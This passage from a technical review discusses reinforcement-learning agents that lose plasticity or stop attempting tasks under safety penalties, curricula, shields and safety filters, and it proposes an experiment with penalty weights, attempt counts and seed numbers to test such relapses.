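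Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, found that SAC loses plasticity mostly early in training, so a staged agent may lose much of it before the protective stage ends. In their hardest tests, which added random noise, unstable value estimates were a bigger problem than plasticity loss. Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, found that how widely an agent explores also matters for PPO.

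This work suggests that lowering the penalty after a relapse might not be enough to restore the agent's performance, though none of it tests frozen agents. In the 2026 reward-curriculum tests, however, agents with new networks did no better in the end than those that kept their old ones, so loss of plasticity was probably not a serious problem there.

### When the protection itself changes

Some drops in reward after a switch are temporary. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a shield, a program that blocks risky actions, and updates it with new information about the environment. After the first update, at 1,000 episodes, reward fell in several tasks and then recovered as the agent adapted. Measuring performance only right after the update would have made the drop look permanent.

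Removing protection altogether is harder for the agent to handle. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) warns that an agent can come to depend on a safety filter, a program that corrects its unsafe actions, and then perform poorly without it. One solution is to keep the filter after training. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) considers it critical to use the same filter in training and deployment, because the agent learns to choose actions that the filter does not need to correct.

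### An experiment that would decide the matter

A decisive experiment needs a task with a rare reward, a real hazard and a known safe route to the goal. One group of agents would train under the full penalty throughout. A second group would train for the same total number of steps, but would start in the protected stage of a curriculum before facing the full penalty. A third group would stay in the protected stage, to show whether performance declines even without a switch.

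The experiment should use several penalty weights. In the first section's worked example, any weight between 0.3 and 96 discourages a beginner but not a skilled, careful agent, so weights such as 1 and 10 would test whether a curriculum prevents freezing. A weight of 100 would check the measurements, since even a skilled agent should freeze at that weight.

Training must continue for a long time after the last switch, because a collapse can start slowly. Suppose an agent tries in 99 per cent of episodes when attempts stop being worthwhile. In the first section's simple model, where a single number controls the probability of trying, this rate stays above 90 per cent for the first 88 per cent of the time it takes to fall to 50 per cent. If the agent has a memory, training should also continue well after the last data from the protected stage have disappeared.

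Researchers should count attempts as well as successes. An attempt could be any episode in which the agent enters the dangerous area between the start and the goal. If the success rate falls from 80 to 20 per cent, the agent may have relapsed into inaction, trying a quarter as often with the same skill, or it may still be trying every time but with much less skill.

Detecting rare relapses also requires many seeds. If one run in ten relapses, an experiment with four seeds has a 66 per cent chance of missing the problem. With 30 seeds, the chance is about 4 per cent.

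Finally, researchers could remove the penalty for some of the agents that stopped attempting the task. If an agent soon reaches the goal again, it had kept its skill and was only avoiding the penalty. If it learns no faster than a new agent, it has lost the skill. If it learns more slowly than a new agent, the earlier training has probably damaged its ability to learn.
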